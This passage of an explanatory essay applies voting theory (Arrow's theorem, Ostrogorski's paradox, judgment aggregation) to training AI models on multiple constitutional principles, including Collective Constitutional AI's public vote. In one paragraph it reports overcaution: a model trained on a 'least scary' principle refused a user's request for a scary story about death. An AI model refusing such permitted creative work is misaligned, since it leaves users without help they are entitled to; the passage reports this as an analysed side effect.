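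Ge and colleagues tried to secure both axioms, first by replacing the individual votes in the loss with majority labels. The best linear fit then satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking, but it still violates Pareto optimality. They prove that the same is true of every rule that must output a linear ranking and uses only the direction of each majority. When no linear reward can match all the majority verdicts, such a rule has to overturn at least one, and it treats a bare majority the same as a unanimous one. Majority labels therefore protect unanimity only if the reward model is flexible enough. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that overrules the fewest votes, also uses the size of each majority, but it can still violate Pareto optimality if it must choose among linear rankings.

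The proposed solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It selects only from linear rankings that respect every unanimous verdict. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it puts the one with the most majority wins first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. If each principle's own ranking is linear, at least one suitable ranking exists, because every principle agrees with the unanimous verdicts. The rule satisfies both axioms and always puts a response first if a majority of voters rank it first. Raising the winner on one ballot never makes it lose.

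In the four-response example, the rule returns the ranking a, b, c′, c, which respects the unanimous preference for c′ over c. But this is the ranking of the two principles that agree, so the third has no influence on the disputed pairs.

Computing the ranking requires solving small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses. Applying the rule also requires knowing which verdicts are unanimous, which can't be determined from the original Constitutional AI labels because only one principle judged each pair. The rule's guarantee covers only the listed responses. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. Hollender and Kraiczy kept to loss-based training because it fits current pipelines, whereas this rule would require a different procedure.

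### Whether real reward models overrule unanimous verdicts

Evidence from real data is limited. The closest measurement is by Nasipuri and colleagues, who counted the unanimous and majority verdicts that linear rewards violated. Their method can add a correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward. In the earlier example of three responses at 0, 1 and 2, a slack of just over 1 lets the middle response come first. The method looks for the smallest total slack that makes the rewards obey all unanimous verdicts and as many majority verdicts as possible. Majority verdicts may form cycles, so it may be impossible to obey them all. The total slack measures how far the voters' verdicts are from anything a linear reward can express.

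A new response has no slack of its own, so its score comes only from the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, which records each annotator's labels separately, their linear reward had 16.12% fewer total violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. This suggests that some violations come from how the reward is fitted and that a different objective can avoid them. But the total combines violations of unanimous and majority verdicts, the voters were human annotators, and the rewards were linear, so the figure does not show how often a full-sized reward model would overrule a constitution's principles.

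*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines larger reward models, including one with 70 billion parameters, and plots the gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses at different levels of annotator agreement. A natural extension would be to count the unanimous verdicts that the models reverse. For principles, a developer could have the feedback model judge held-out pairs under every principle, keep the pairs on which all principles agree, and count how often the reward model prefers the other response. Some reversals would come from noisy labels or too little training rather than from the restricted form of the reward. Repeating the count with more data and larger reward models would help separate these causes.

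## Collective Constitutional AI: people choose the principles, principles judge the responses

The methods discussed so far start from principles that researchers wrote or extracted from data. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public participation in technology, let about a thousand Americans propose and vote on the principles, then trained a model on the result. In this method, people vote on principles, and the principles then vote on responses. The response that wins the second vote can differ from the one most of the people would have chosen.

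### How the public wrote a constitution

The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the organisers chose Constitutional AI because written principles give the public a direct way to steer a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted more spam.

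Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant voted on fewer than 40 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, along with requests for things that training on principles could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

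Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The score protects the smaller group from being outvoted. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agree with another. The first statement has slightly more support overall, about 88% compared with 86%, but it scores 0.71 and the second scores 0.74.

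The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then kept the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. This set the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement in the example would pass. Whether a statement passes therefore depends partly on votes about other statements, because those votes affect both the opinion groups and the cut-off. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", which produced 75 principles.

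### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's 58 principles, using Bai and colleagues' 2022 method. The two runs used the same data, settings and random seed, and differed only in the constitution. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

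| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who compared the models' responses, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant. (Their text treats the last row as harmlessness, although their table labels it "harmfulness".)

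On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. The principle about accessibility may explain that reduction, but with one training run per constitution, some of the difference could be chance. Although its principles came from a representative sample, the public model reflected the opinions of every US political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public principles on impartiality, which probably led the model to decline more questions of opinion. The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to take a view.

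None of these tests measures whether a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The experiment therefore shows that a public constitution can produce a usable model, but not how faithfully the judging of responses reflects the public's choice of principles.

### Weight that nobody voted on

Training draws one principle at random for each label, so each of the 75 principles determines about 1.3% of the labels. An idea's weight therefore depends on how many principles express it, which the researchers decided when they merged statements.

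The researchers merged statements by hand so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people submitted it. Three statements about people with disabilities became one principle, while a dozen about reliability and honesty became eight merged statements. The final list, in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), contains at least five differently worded principles about choosing a truthful or accurate response. These five determine one label in 15, compared with one in 75 for the principle on disabilities, a ratio that no participant voted on. Anthropic's own list has similar repetition, with four of its 58 principles concerning offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures.

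Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and weighting the random draw by consensus score or another measure. The scores of the 275 statements range from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. If the chance of a draw were proportional to score, the highest-scoring statement would be drawn about 24 times as often as the lowest-scoring one, but only about 1.4 times as often as one with the median score. Statements that the cut-off excluded, including those that divided the two groups, would gain some influence over the labels. But consensus scores measure agreement rather than importance. A person can agree that an AI system should be friendly and that it should not endorse torture, yet care far more about the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every statement equal weight and left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

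Rewording a statement can also change how strict it is. Even if two responses are both respectful, "Choose the response that is most respectful" still favours one of them. Another principle is "Choose the response that is least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. Someone who thinks a chatbot should not frighten people might still want it to write a horror story on request.

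An and Du say it is an open problem who should choose the weights of a learned voting rule and how others could contest that choice. In this experiment, the researchers largely chose the weights through the cut-off, the merging and the rule for drawing principles. Merging by hand also limits what anyone could gain by submitting one idea in many forms.

### Principles from reasons and values

A later method, Grounded Constitutional AI, derives principles from texts that people have already written, without a vote. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of text: reasons that annotators gave for preferring one response to another, and survey answers about how AI systems should behave in general. A language model turns these texts into candidate principles. The method then groups similar candidates, and a language model summarises the most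 central ones in each group.

The written reasons address a weakness of Inverse Constitutional AI, which has to infer people's reasons from their choices. In one comparison, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one, finding the shorter one dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that explanation, a language model might infer a principle in favour of detail.

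The general survey answers cover concerns such as safety and fairness, which people comparing ordinary responses seldom mention because the models they are testing rarely fail in those ways. Bell and colleagues therefore took five principles from each source. They ranked the principles based on reasons by how well they predicted the annotators' choices, and those based on survey answers by how similar the statements in each group were, as a rough sign of consensus. Giving the two sources equal weight was again the designers' decision. Bell and colleagues call the result only a candidate constitution, because the people it is meant to represent have never seen the final principles and should discuss and ratify them first.

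### Judging responses one principle at a time

Conitzer and colleagues sketch a system in which people judge responses. Each respondent ranks several responses and justifies the ranking by stating how well each response satisfies the principles on a fixed menu. The system learns one rating per principle and then learns how to combine the ratings. Conitzer and colleagues place this design between Constitutional AI, which relies entirely on principles, and RLHF, which doesn't use them.

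Combining people's judgments within each principle first can produce the opposite of the majority's overall preference. Suppose five people compare responses X and Y on three principles, and each person's overall preference is for the response they judge better on at least two.

| Person | Harmlessness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
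| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

Y wins on every principle by three to two, but three of the five people prefer X. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after Moisei Ostrogorski, a political scientist who criticised parties around 1900 for making voters accept a bundle of positions.

If the system settles each principle by majority, all three principles favour Y. Any rule for the second step that satisfies Pareto optimality must then choose Y, even if it is learned from people's overall rankings. A weighted sum could favour X only by giving some principle a negative weight.

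There is a case for either response. Nine of the 15 individual judgments favour Y, and each of X's supporters thinks Y is better on one principle. But choosing Y overrules three of the five people, who each prefer X after considering all three principles.

The paradox requires fairly close votes. For most people to prefer X, more than half of them must each favour X on more than half of the principles, so X must receive more than a quarter of all judgments. The paradox therefore cannot occur if Y wins by an average of at least 75% to 25%. The paradox also depends on how the menu divides up the principles. If helpfulness appeared three times in different words, person 1 would favour Y on three principles out of five and so prefer Y overall by the same counting rule. Y would then have a majority of the people too.

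### Approved principles that cannot all hold

A vote on principles can go wrong even before anyone compares responses. Judgment aggregation studies how a group can combine yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements. Adopting a constitution is such a problem if people accept or reject each proposed principle and some combinations of principles cannot be followed together. For example, three people might vote as follows on how a chatbot should handle questions about medicines.

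| Person | Answer questions about doses | Tailor any answer about doses to the user's health | Never tailor advice to a user's health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each person's position is consistent. The third person, for instance, would rather the chatbot gave no doses than gave them without considering the user's health. But when a user asks about a dose, no chatbot can follow all three rules that the majority approves.

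The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies when the statements include two independent claims, a compound of the two such as "both are true", and the negations of these statements. No rule can then do all of the following:

- accept any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person is consistent;
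- treat all people equally;
- decide each statement only from people's judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement;
- always produce a consistent set of collective judgments that answers every question.

Collective Constitutional AI drops the requirement to answer every question. Participants voted on a statement that an AI system should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and on another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The constitution includes neither statement because neither won enough agreement across the two groups.

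The high cut-off also makes outright contradictions unlikely. If k statements cannot all hold together, every consistent person rejects at least one, so the statements' average support cannot exceed (k − 1)/k. Given the sizes of the two opinion groups, a score of 0.723 requires agreement from at least about 82% of participants. If everyone had voted consistently on every statement, no contradictory set of five or fewer could have passed, but each person voted on only a fraction of the statements, so this is not guaranteed.

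Principles can still conflict in the second vote, because instructions to choose the "most" or "least" of something can rank particular responses differently even though they do not contradict one another as written. One public principle favours the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", while others favour the response that is least harmful or least encourages unlawful acts. If a user asks for help with a crime, the participants' votes do not determine which of these principles should prevail.

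### Deliberation, whole constitutions, or one level only

Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants discuss the statements before voting, which could help even if they still disagree. Suppose discussion leads them to line up from most permissive to most cautious, with the supporters of each statement at one end and its opponents at the other. List later proved that majority judgments are then consistent. With an odd number of people, the majority judgments match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. The three people in the medicine example cannot line up this way because each is the only opponent of one rule, so whoever stood in the middle would have supporters of the rule they alone oppose on both sides. Discussion might not produce an ordering of people that works for hundreds of statements.

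Another option is to vote on complete constitutions, each already checked for consistency. A survey by Bell and colleagues suggests that people judge a set of principles differently from its parts. Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred the Grounded Constitutional AI constitution to one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both. Their personal agreement with the two sets of principles did not differ significantly, and they rated the less popular constitution's principles as fairer. A likely reason is that a set can have a serious gap even if each of its principles is good. One participant chose the grounded constitution because only it addressed false or harmful information. Voters could not express that kind of reason if they voted on each principle separately.

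But 275 statements can form more than 10^82 sets, so someone has to draw up a shortlist, which gives that person considerable power over the result. Votes between three or more constitutions can also form a Condorcet cycle.

The remaining option is to let people decide at one level only. In the Ostrogorski example, Y wins if they choose the principles and accept whatever follows, while X wins if they choose between responses directly, in which case principles at most explain the choice. Voting on principles produces a written standard that developers can apply to prompts no participant considered, but it may lead to responses that most participants would reject. Voting on responses avoids this for the cases people judge, but it leaves no agreed reasons to apply to new ones. This difference also matters when comparing the legitimacy of constitutions and direct human feedback. Huang and colleagues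 propose showing participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases. This could reveal where people's principles conflict with their verdicts on responses, though someone would still have to decide which should prevail.

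## What Arrow's theorem implies when the voters are principles

Under both the Borda count and the Copeland rule, a third response can change the order of the other two. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem implies that if principles supply only rankings, any rule that prevents this by satisfying IIA must sometimes overrule a unanimous verdict, sometimes fail to return a ranking, or always follow one principle. Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem applies to principles, because its proof relies on profiles that a given set of principles may never produce.

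### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a finite number of principles each rank the same three or more responses, with ties allowed, and a rule turns every possible combination of their rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow proved that if the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA, one principle is a dictator, meaning that the overall ranking always follows its strict preferences.

The proof uses decisive groups of principles. A group is decisive if the rule ranks one response above another whenever every principle in the group does, regardless of how the other principles rank them. By Pareto optimality, the group of all principles is decisive. The proof shrinks this group, keeping it decisive, until only one principle is left.

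The proof first shows that a group of principles that can decide one pair of responses can decide every pair. Suppose the rule ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A and all the other principles prefer B. Take a profile in which the group ranks the responses A, B, C, and the others put B first and order A and C in any way. The rule puts A above B by assumption and B above C by Pareto optimality, so it must put A above C. By IIA, the position of B cannot affect how the rule ranks A and C. The rule therefore puts A above C whenever the group does, however the other principles rank them, and similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

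The shrinking step can start from the example about wine and sleeping pills, in which three cautious principles rank the responses A, B, C and two helpfulness principles rank them B, C, A. All five prefer B to C, so the rule puts B above C. Only the cautious three prefer A to C. If the rule puts A above C, they have prevailed against all the others, which makes them decisive on every pair. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B is also above A. Only the two helpfulness principles prefer B to A, so they have prevailed alone and are decisive on every pair.

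The same argument then applies within the winning camp. Suppose the three cautious principles won, and harmlessness ranks the responses A, B, C, the other two cautious principles rank them B, C, A, and the helpfulness principles rank them C, A, B. Either harmlessness alone or the other two cautious principles together must now be decisive. Repeating this step eventually leaves one decisive principle, the dictator.

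Each step of the proof uses a new profile, so the rule has to accept profiles that nobody has observed. Each step also applies the rule's ranking of a pair in one profile to every other profile where the voters rank that pair the same way, as IIA permits. The Borda count departs from the argument at the first split. It ranks A above C, as only the cautious three do, but it ranks B above A even though the same three rank A above B. The Copeland rule is consistent with the argument at that split, but the next profile produces a majority cycle, and the rule returns a three-way tie.

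All the methods described so far give up at least one of the conditions. A single Constitutional AI label involves only two responses, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the reward model fitted to many labels follows the Borda count and gives up IIA. Collective Constitutional AI labels responses the same way, so it also gives up IIA. The majority vote in the Inverse Constitutional AI paper does not always return a ranking of three responses. A reward model trained on majority labels does, but it gives up IIA. OpenAI's rule-based rewards use scores instead of rankings. A linear reward model fitted to comparisons gives up IIA and can also violate Pareto optimality.

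A developer gains little by having the rule choose only a winner instead of a full ranking, even though a user receives only one response. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that select one winner or a set of acceptable options. Okasha notes that the impossibility returns if choices from different sets of options must be reasonably consistent with one another.

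### Can principles produce every profile?

Okasha argues that Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for scientific criteria as for people. A theory that does better on every criterion should rank higher overall. The order of two theories should not depend on a third. If all the criteria matter, no single one should always determine the overall ranking. And the rule for combining the criteria should work for any rankings they produce. Kuhn worried that scientists have too many acceptable ways to combine their criteria, but if Okasha is right, they have none when they use only rankings.

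Letting a principle abstain when it cannot compare two options does not avoid the problem. Okasha suggests treating such options as tied. A principle may then have A tied with B and B tied with C, but A above C. The theorem still holds, because it requires voters' strict preferences to be transitive but not their ties.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that a rule need not accept every profile, because it makes no sense to require it to handle rankings that could not possibly be correct. He builds a small model of science with seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data. If each criterion could rank the theories in any way, there would be 2,236,627,849 profiles. But the content of a theory settles how simple it is, so the simplicity ranking never changes. The ranking by fit depends on the data, and the model has only 511 possible bodies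 of data, so there are at most 511 profiles. Morreau also cites a 1985 article by the philosopher Susan Hurley on what Arrow's theorem means for how an individual forms preferences from competing considerations.

His objection seems even stronger for principles. A, B and C are fixed texts that answer a fixed question. If C is more harmful than B, the same text could not have been less harmful in the same world. Five principles could in theory rank three responses in 371,293 ways, counting ties, but on this view only one of those profiles is possible. IIA only relates the verdicts in different profiles, so every voting rule would then satisfy it, even the Borda count.

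One reply is available here that isn't available in Morreau's simplicity example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow wanted rules to handle many profiles because people choose a rule before they know one another's preferences. A developer likewise chooses a training method before the feedback model judges any response, and the method has to return some reward whatever the judgments are. Nobody can work out the model's rankings from the texts in advance, and the rankings are less fixed than the texts. In the majority-voting experiments described earlier, a model that judged the same pair twice contradicted itself about one time in five.

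This makes unrestricted domain a reasonable requirement for a procedure, but it also makes the theorem matter less in practice. Arrow's theorem shows only that a rule must fail on at least one profile, and that profile may be rare. If the failure requires all five principles to rank the muddled answer first, it would happen only through a very unlikely series of errors by the feedback model.

### One fixed ranking can be enough to escape

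In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha accepts Morreau's point that some criteria rank given theories in only one way. But he denies that this avoids Arrow's impossibility result, because many restricted sets of profiles still force a dictatorship. The result still holds if the remaining profiles are varied enough.

A case with two principles shows how a fixed ranking can help. Suppose harmlessness always ranks the responses A, B, C, while helpfulness can rank them in any order. Consider a rule that always puts C last and lets helpfulness decide between A and B. The rule always returns a ranking, and it satisfies IIA because its ordering of each pair depends only on how the principles rank that pair. It satisfies Pareto optimality because harmlessness never prefers C to another response, and whenever both principles prefer A to B, so does the rule. Neither principle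 is a dictator, since helpfulness can put B above A against harmlessness, and the rule agrees with harmlessness in ranking C last even when helpfulness ranks it first.

However, the rule awkwardly lets harmlessness alone decide any contest with C, and helpfulness alone decide between A and B. Okasha reports a result by the economist John Weymark that explains why. When one criterion is fixed, the other is free and neither allows ties, some rules do meet Arrow's other conditions. But under any such rule, a single criterion controls at least one pair among any three options, making it a dictator over that pair.

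A developer would also have trouble applying such a rule to new prompts. The rule treats A and B differently from A and C, although harmlessness orders both pairs the same way, so someone would have to decide which principle controls each new pair.

### Many prompts in place of many profiles

The alternatives in Arrow's theorem stay the same from profile to profile, but training covers thousands of prompts, and the principles rank the responses to each one differently. Treating the labels "first response", "second response" and "third response" as the alternatives, with each prompt supplying a new profile, would make unrestricted domain look far more realistic. Morreau argues, however, that using labels this way changes another of the theorem's conditions, IIA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* explain, ordinary IIA requires consistent verdicts on one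 pair of alternatives, but if the labels stand for different responses each time, it also requires consistency between one pair and another.

That extra requirement is called strong neutrality. If every principle orders one pair of responses the same way it orders another pair, the rule must give both pairs the same result. This is much stronger than the neutrality in May's theorem, which concerns only swapping the two options in a single contest.

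With strong neutrality, an impossibility theorem no longer needs the same responses to appear in many profiles. Morreau credits Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, with pioneering such single-profile theorems in 1976. They were answering the objection that only people's actual preferences matter, so that a rule need not handle any others. Morreau proves a variant that covers both one profile and several. It assumes that

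- the criteria are finite in number and supply only rankings;
- the rule always returns a ranking and respects unanimous strict preferences;
- the rule is strongly neutral;
- for every way in which the criteria could rank three items, some three of the actual alternatives are ranked in that way.

The last condition is richness, which for a single-profile theorem means that every pattern has to occur somewhere in the one profile. If all four conditions hold, one criterion is a dictator.

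A fixed criterion does not prevent richness. Morreau constructs twelve theories whose simplicity never changes, along with 52 bodies of data, and shows that every pattern of simplicity and fit appears for some three of the theories. Different groups of three have different simplicity rankings. In one group the theories are equally simple, in another they are clearly ordered from simplest to most complex, and two more groups cover the remaining cases. Within each group, suitable data can produce any ranking by fit.

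Prompts could do the same for principles. Morreau's proof only requires comparisons within groups of two or three alternatives, so it also works if each group consists of responses to one prompt. There is no need to judge whether an answer about sleeping pills is more harmful than one about wasps. Leaving ties aside, five principles can rank three responses in 1,296 different patterns, if patterns that differ only in how the responses are labeled count as one. The 2022 Constitutional AI experiment used more than 180,000 prompts, so the number of prompts is unlikely to be the obstacle, although each would need three responses instead of two.

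Overlap between principles is a more serious obstacle. Two principles that differ only in word order will almost never rank three responses in opposite ways. Principles that always agree can count as one voter, and the theorem then gives all the power to their shared ranking. Principles that usually agree are harder to handle, because they can't be merged but may never produce the more extreme patterns. A developer could test for richness by having the feedback model rank sets of three responses under every principle and recording which patterns occur.

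### The case against treating all pairs alike

Even with rich data, someone who rejects strong neutrality need not accept the theorem's conclusion. Morreau notes that the right balance between simplicity and fit may differ between ecology and physics, but he still thinks some consistency among similar cases is part of what makes a procedure principled. OpenAI's rule-based rewards similarly use separate weights for requests that call for refusal and requests that call for compliance. Such a method could be neutral within each type of request without being neutral across types. The theorem would then apply to each type separately, provided the responses to it were varied enough.

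Rankings also leave out how strongly each principle favours one response over another. Suppose one bread recipe is slightly safer than another because it mentions oven gloves, but the other is much easier to follow. Suppose also that one answer about a toxic gas is far safer than another, which is slightly more informative. In both cases, harmlessness favours the first response and helpfulness the second. A strongly neutral rule that uses only rankings must therefore decide both cases the same way, even though most people would want the clearer recipe and the safer answer about the gas.

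The objection to neutrality here is an objection to using only rankings. A rule that took the size of the differences into account could consistently treat the two pairs differently. This is a good reason to think that Arrow's theorem, when applied to principles, mainly counts against methods that discard this information.

### Giving up IIA

A developer who keeps to rankings can give up IIA by using a rule such as Borda or Copeland. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow is that avoiding dictators, ruling groups and vetoes requires some weakening of IIA. But many different rules then become available, and they can disagree completely, as Conitzer and colleagues illustrate with an example of 23 voters and three options.

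| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, so it removes C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the pairwise majority results, which form a cycle here, and drops the one with the smallest margin, A's one-vote lead over B, so B comes first. If the voters were principles, three defensible training methods would teach the model three different answers. Arrow's conditions don't determine which method is best, so a developer needs another argument, such as one for or against the Borda count's tendency to favor compromise.

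### Scores that principles can share

The economist Amartya Sen approached the problem by replacing each voter's ranking with numerical scores, which give the rule more information. He asked how far the scores must be comparable between voters. Okasha explains that when the voters are criteria, the corresponding question is whether a gain on one criterion can be compared with a loss on another.

Scores that measure the size of each difference are not enough by themselves to avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose each principle has its own scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so that a developer can multiply one principle's scores by any positive number and add any constant without changing their meaning. If two responses score 0.9 and 0.5 for helpfulness, multiplying by 0.25 and adding 0.375 gives 0.6 and 0.5. Such a change can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. If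 the verdict between two responses depends only on their own scores, and changes of scale cannot affect it, then it can depend only on which response scores higher on each principle. The rule therefore uses only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

Comparable units remove the impossibility, which is how a weighted sum can satisfy the score version of IIA. A rule can also avoid the impossibility without a shared unit. Okasha cites a result by Kai-yuen Tsui and Weymark for scales with a natural zero and no negative values, such as length. Percentage changes on these scales can be compared, and multiplying the scores gives an acceptable rule. Bayesian reasoning multiplies in this way, ranking each hypothesis by its prior probability times the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis.

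In the earlier example about a wasps' nest, response A scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, while B scored 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows how changing the harmlessness scale affects the results of the two ways of combining the scores.

| Harmlessness scores | Sum for A | Sum for B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Doubled | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
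| Lowered by 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

When a developer adds the principles' scores, doubling one principle's scores can change the winner, but subtracting a constant from them cannot. When the developer multiplies the scores instead, subtracting a constant can change the winner and doubling cannot. A developer who multiplies therefore needs to know what a score of zero means for each principle, but not how a unit of helpfulness compares with a unit of harmlessness. A zero on any principle also makes the product zero, as with Sparrow's soft veto.

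According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, voters can also avoid Arrow's result by using a common set of grades. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) considers grades for scientific theories. For AI training, a feedback model could grade each response good, fair or poor on every principle, and the rule could rank responses by their middle grade. Response A, with three goods and two poors, would rank above response B, with two goods and three fairs, because A's middle grade is good and B's is fair. Adding another response doesn't change these grades, as long as the feedback model grades each response separately. But "fair" for harmlessness has to be about as acceptable as "fair" for helpfulness, so this method also depends on a comparison between principles.

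Philosophers disagree about how often such comparisons are possible. Okasha points out that probabilities have a fixed scale, so comparing them is always meaningful in the technical sense that no permitted change of scale can reverse the comparison. He adds that the comparison may still serve no purpose. This warning fits feedback models well, because their probabilities measure confidence rather than importance. Jacob Stegenga argued that the criteria scientists use are seldom comparable enough for Sen's escape. In reply, Okasha concedes that the escape works only in some cases, and mentions early research on voters whose scores have different kinds of scale. A constitution could well need to mix scales in this way, because the false statements in a response can be counted, while a principle about sounding like Martin Luther King Jr. may only allow responses to be ranked.

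Comparable scores also bring back Kuhn's problem, that several rules are acceptable rather than one. The sum, the product and the median grade can all meet suitable versions of Arrow's conditions, and they can pick different winners. Okasha concludes that science may go from having no acceptable rule to having too many, unless further conditions narrow the choice.

### Restricting the profiles

Majority votes between pairs of responses always produce a consistent ranking if the number of principles is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. To see what single-peaked means, suppose the responses are ordered from most cautious to most permissive. The rankings are single-peaked if each principle ranks one response highest and, on either side of it, ranks responses lower the further away they are.

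The original wine example has this structure if the responses are placed on a line in the order A, B, C. The cautious principles favour one end and the helpfulness principles favour the middle. When the principle about being mistaken for a doctor's advice ranked them C, A, B instead, it put both ends above the middle, so the structure disappeared, and the majorities formed a cycle.

A developer cannot count on single-peaked rankings, because responses differ in more than caution. C, for example, was worse than B because it was muddled, not because it was more permissive. Okasha considers a simpler restriction in which two criteria always pull in opposite directions, but he doubts that such strict trade-offs are common, and those that exist may not be the kind that prevents the impossibility. Helpfulness and harmlessness don't always pull in opposite directions either. They conflict on some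 requests, but a better answer to a first-aid question is often both more helpful and less harmful.

### Letting one principle dictate

The remaining option is to accept a dictator. Arrow ruled dictators out because they conflict with democratic ideals, which concern people. A principle against evasiveness has no interests, so always overruling it does not wrong it. A person may still suffer if the principle protected something that mattered to them, such as a patient's access to medical information. But that is an objection to the resulting behaviour, and one would judge it by the responses rather than by whether every principle had a share of power.

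A dictator can also let other principles influence the final ranking. Okasha distinguishes a strong dictator, whose ties also become ties in the final ranking, from an ordinary one, whose ties other principles may break. Lexical priority is a chain of ordinary dictators, each breaking the ties left by those above it. It satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA and returns a ranking for every profile.

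A developer may want such an order for grave harms. Unlike under a typical weighted sum, a response's tone or clarity can never make up for usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, as long as the grader recognises the harm.

The drawback appears when the difference on the top principle is small. If harmlessness comes first, a response that is very slightly safer beats one that is far more helpful. Since graders usually return probabilities with many decimal places, exact ties will be rare, and the lower principles will hardly ever affect the ranking. In the wine example, harmlessness alone would set the ranking as A, B, C, and the other four principles would have no influence.

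Okasha's main objection to dictatorship in science applies here too. A theory that fits every data point closely also fits the errors in the data, which is a problem for a strict empiricist who wants fit to overrule every other criterion. Judgments of harmlessness also contain errors. If two responses are equally harmless and the grader gives one 0.71 and the other 0.70 by chance, lexical priority selects the first even if the second is much more helpful. Reinforcement learning would then reward the model for whatever features of a text happen to produce such errors.

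The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, but how a developer does this matters. Suppose the developer ranks two responses by harmlessness if their harmlessness scores differ by more than 0.05, and by helpfulness otherwise. Let the three responses have these scores.

| Response | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.3 |

A and B are close on harmlessness, so helpfulness decides between them and A wins. B beats C for the same reason. But C is 0.08 more harmless than A, so C beats A. The three verdicts form a cycle, so the rule no longer returns a ranking.

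Fixed categories avoid this. If the first principle only separates gravely harmful responses from all others, responses in the same category tie, and these ties are common and consistent. However, a tiny difference in score at the boundary can decide the outcome. Much of the original problem also remains, because most candidate responses to ordinary questions will fall in the acceptable category, where the first principle ranks them equally. If the developer wants a rule for the remaining principles that uses only their rankings, follows them when they are unanimous and satisfies IIA, Arrow's theorem applies again and requires a second dictator. To avoid a second dictator, the developer can make the first principle absolute and combine the others with a weighted sum, so that scores need to be comparable only for less serious matters.

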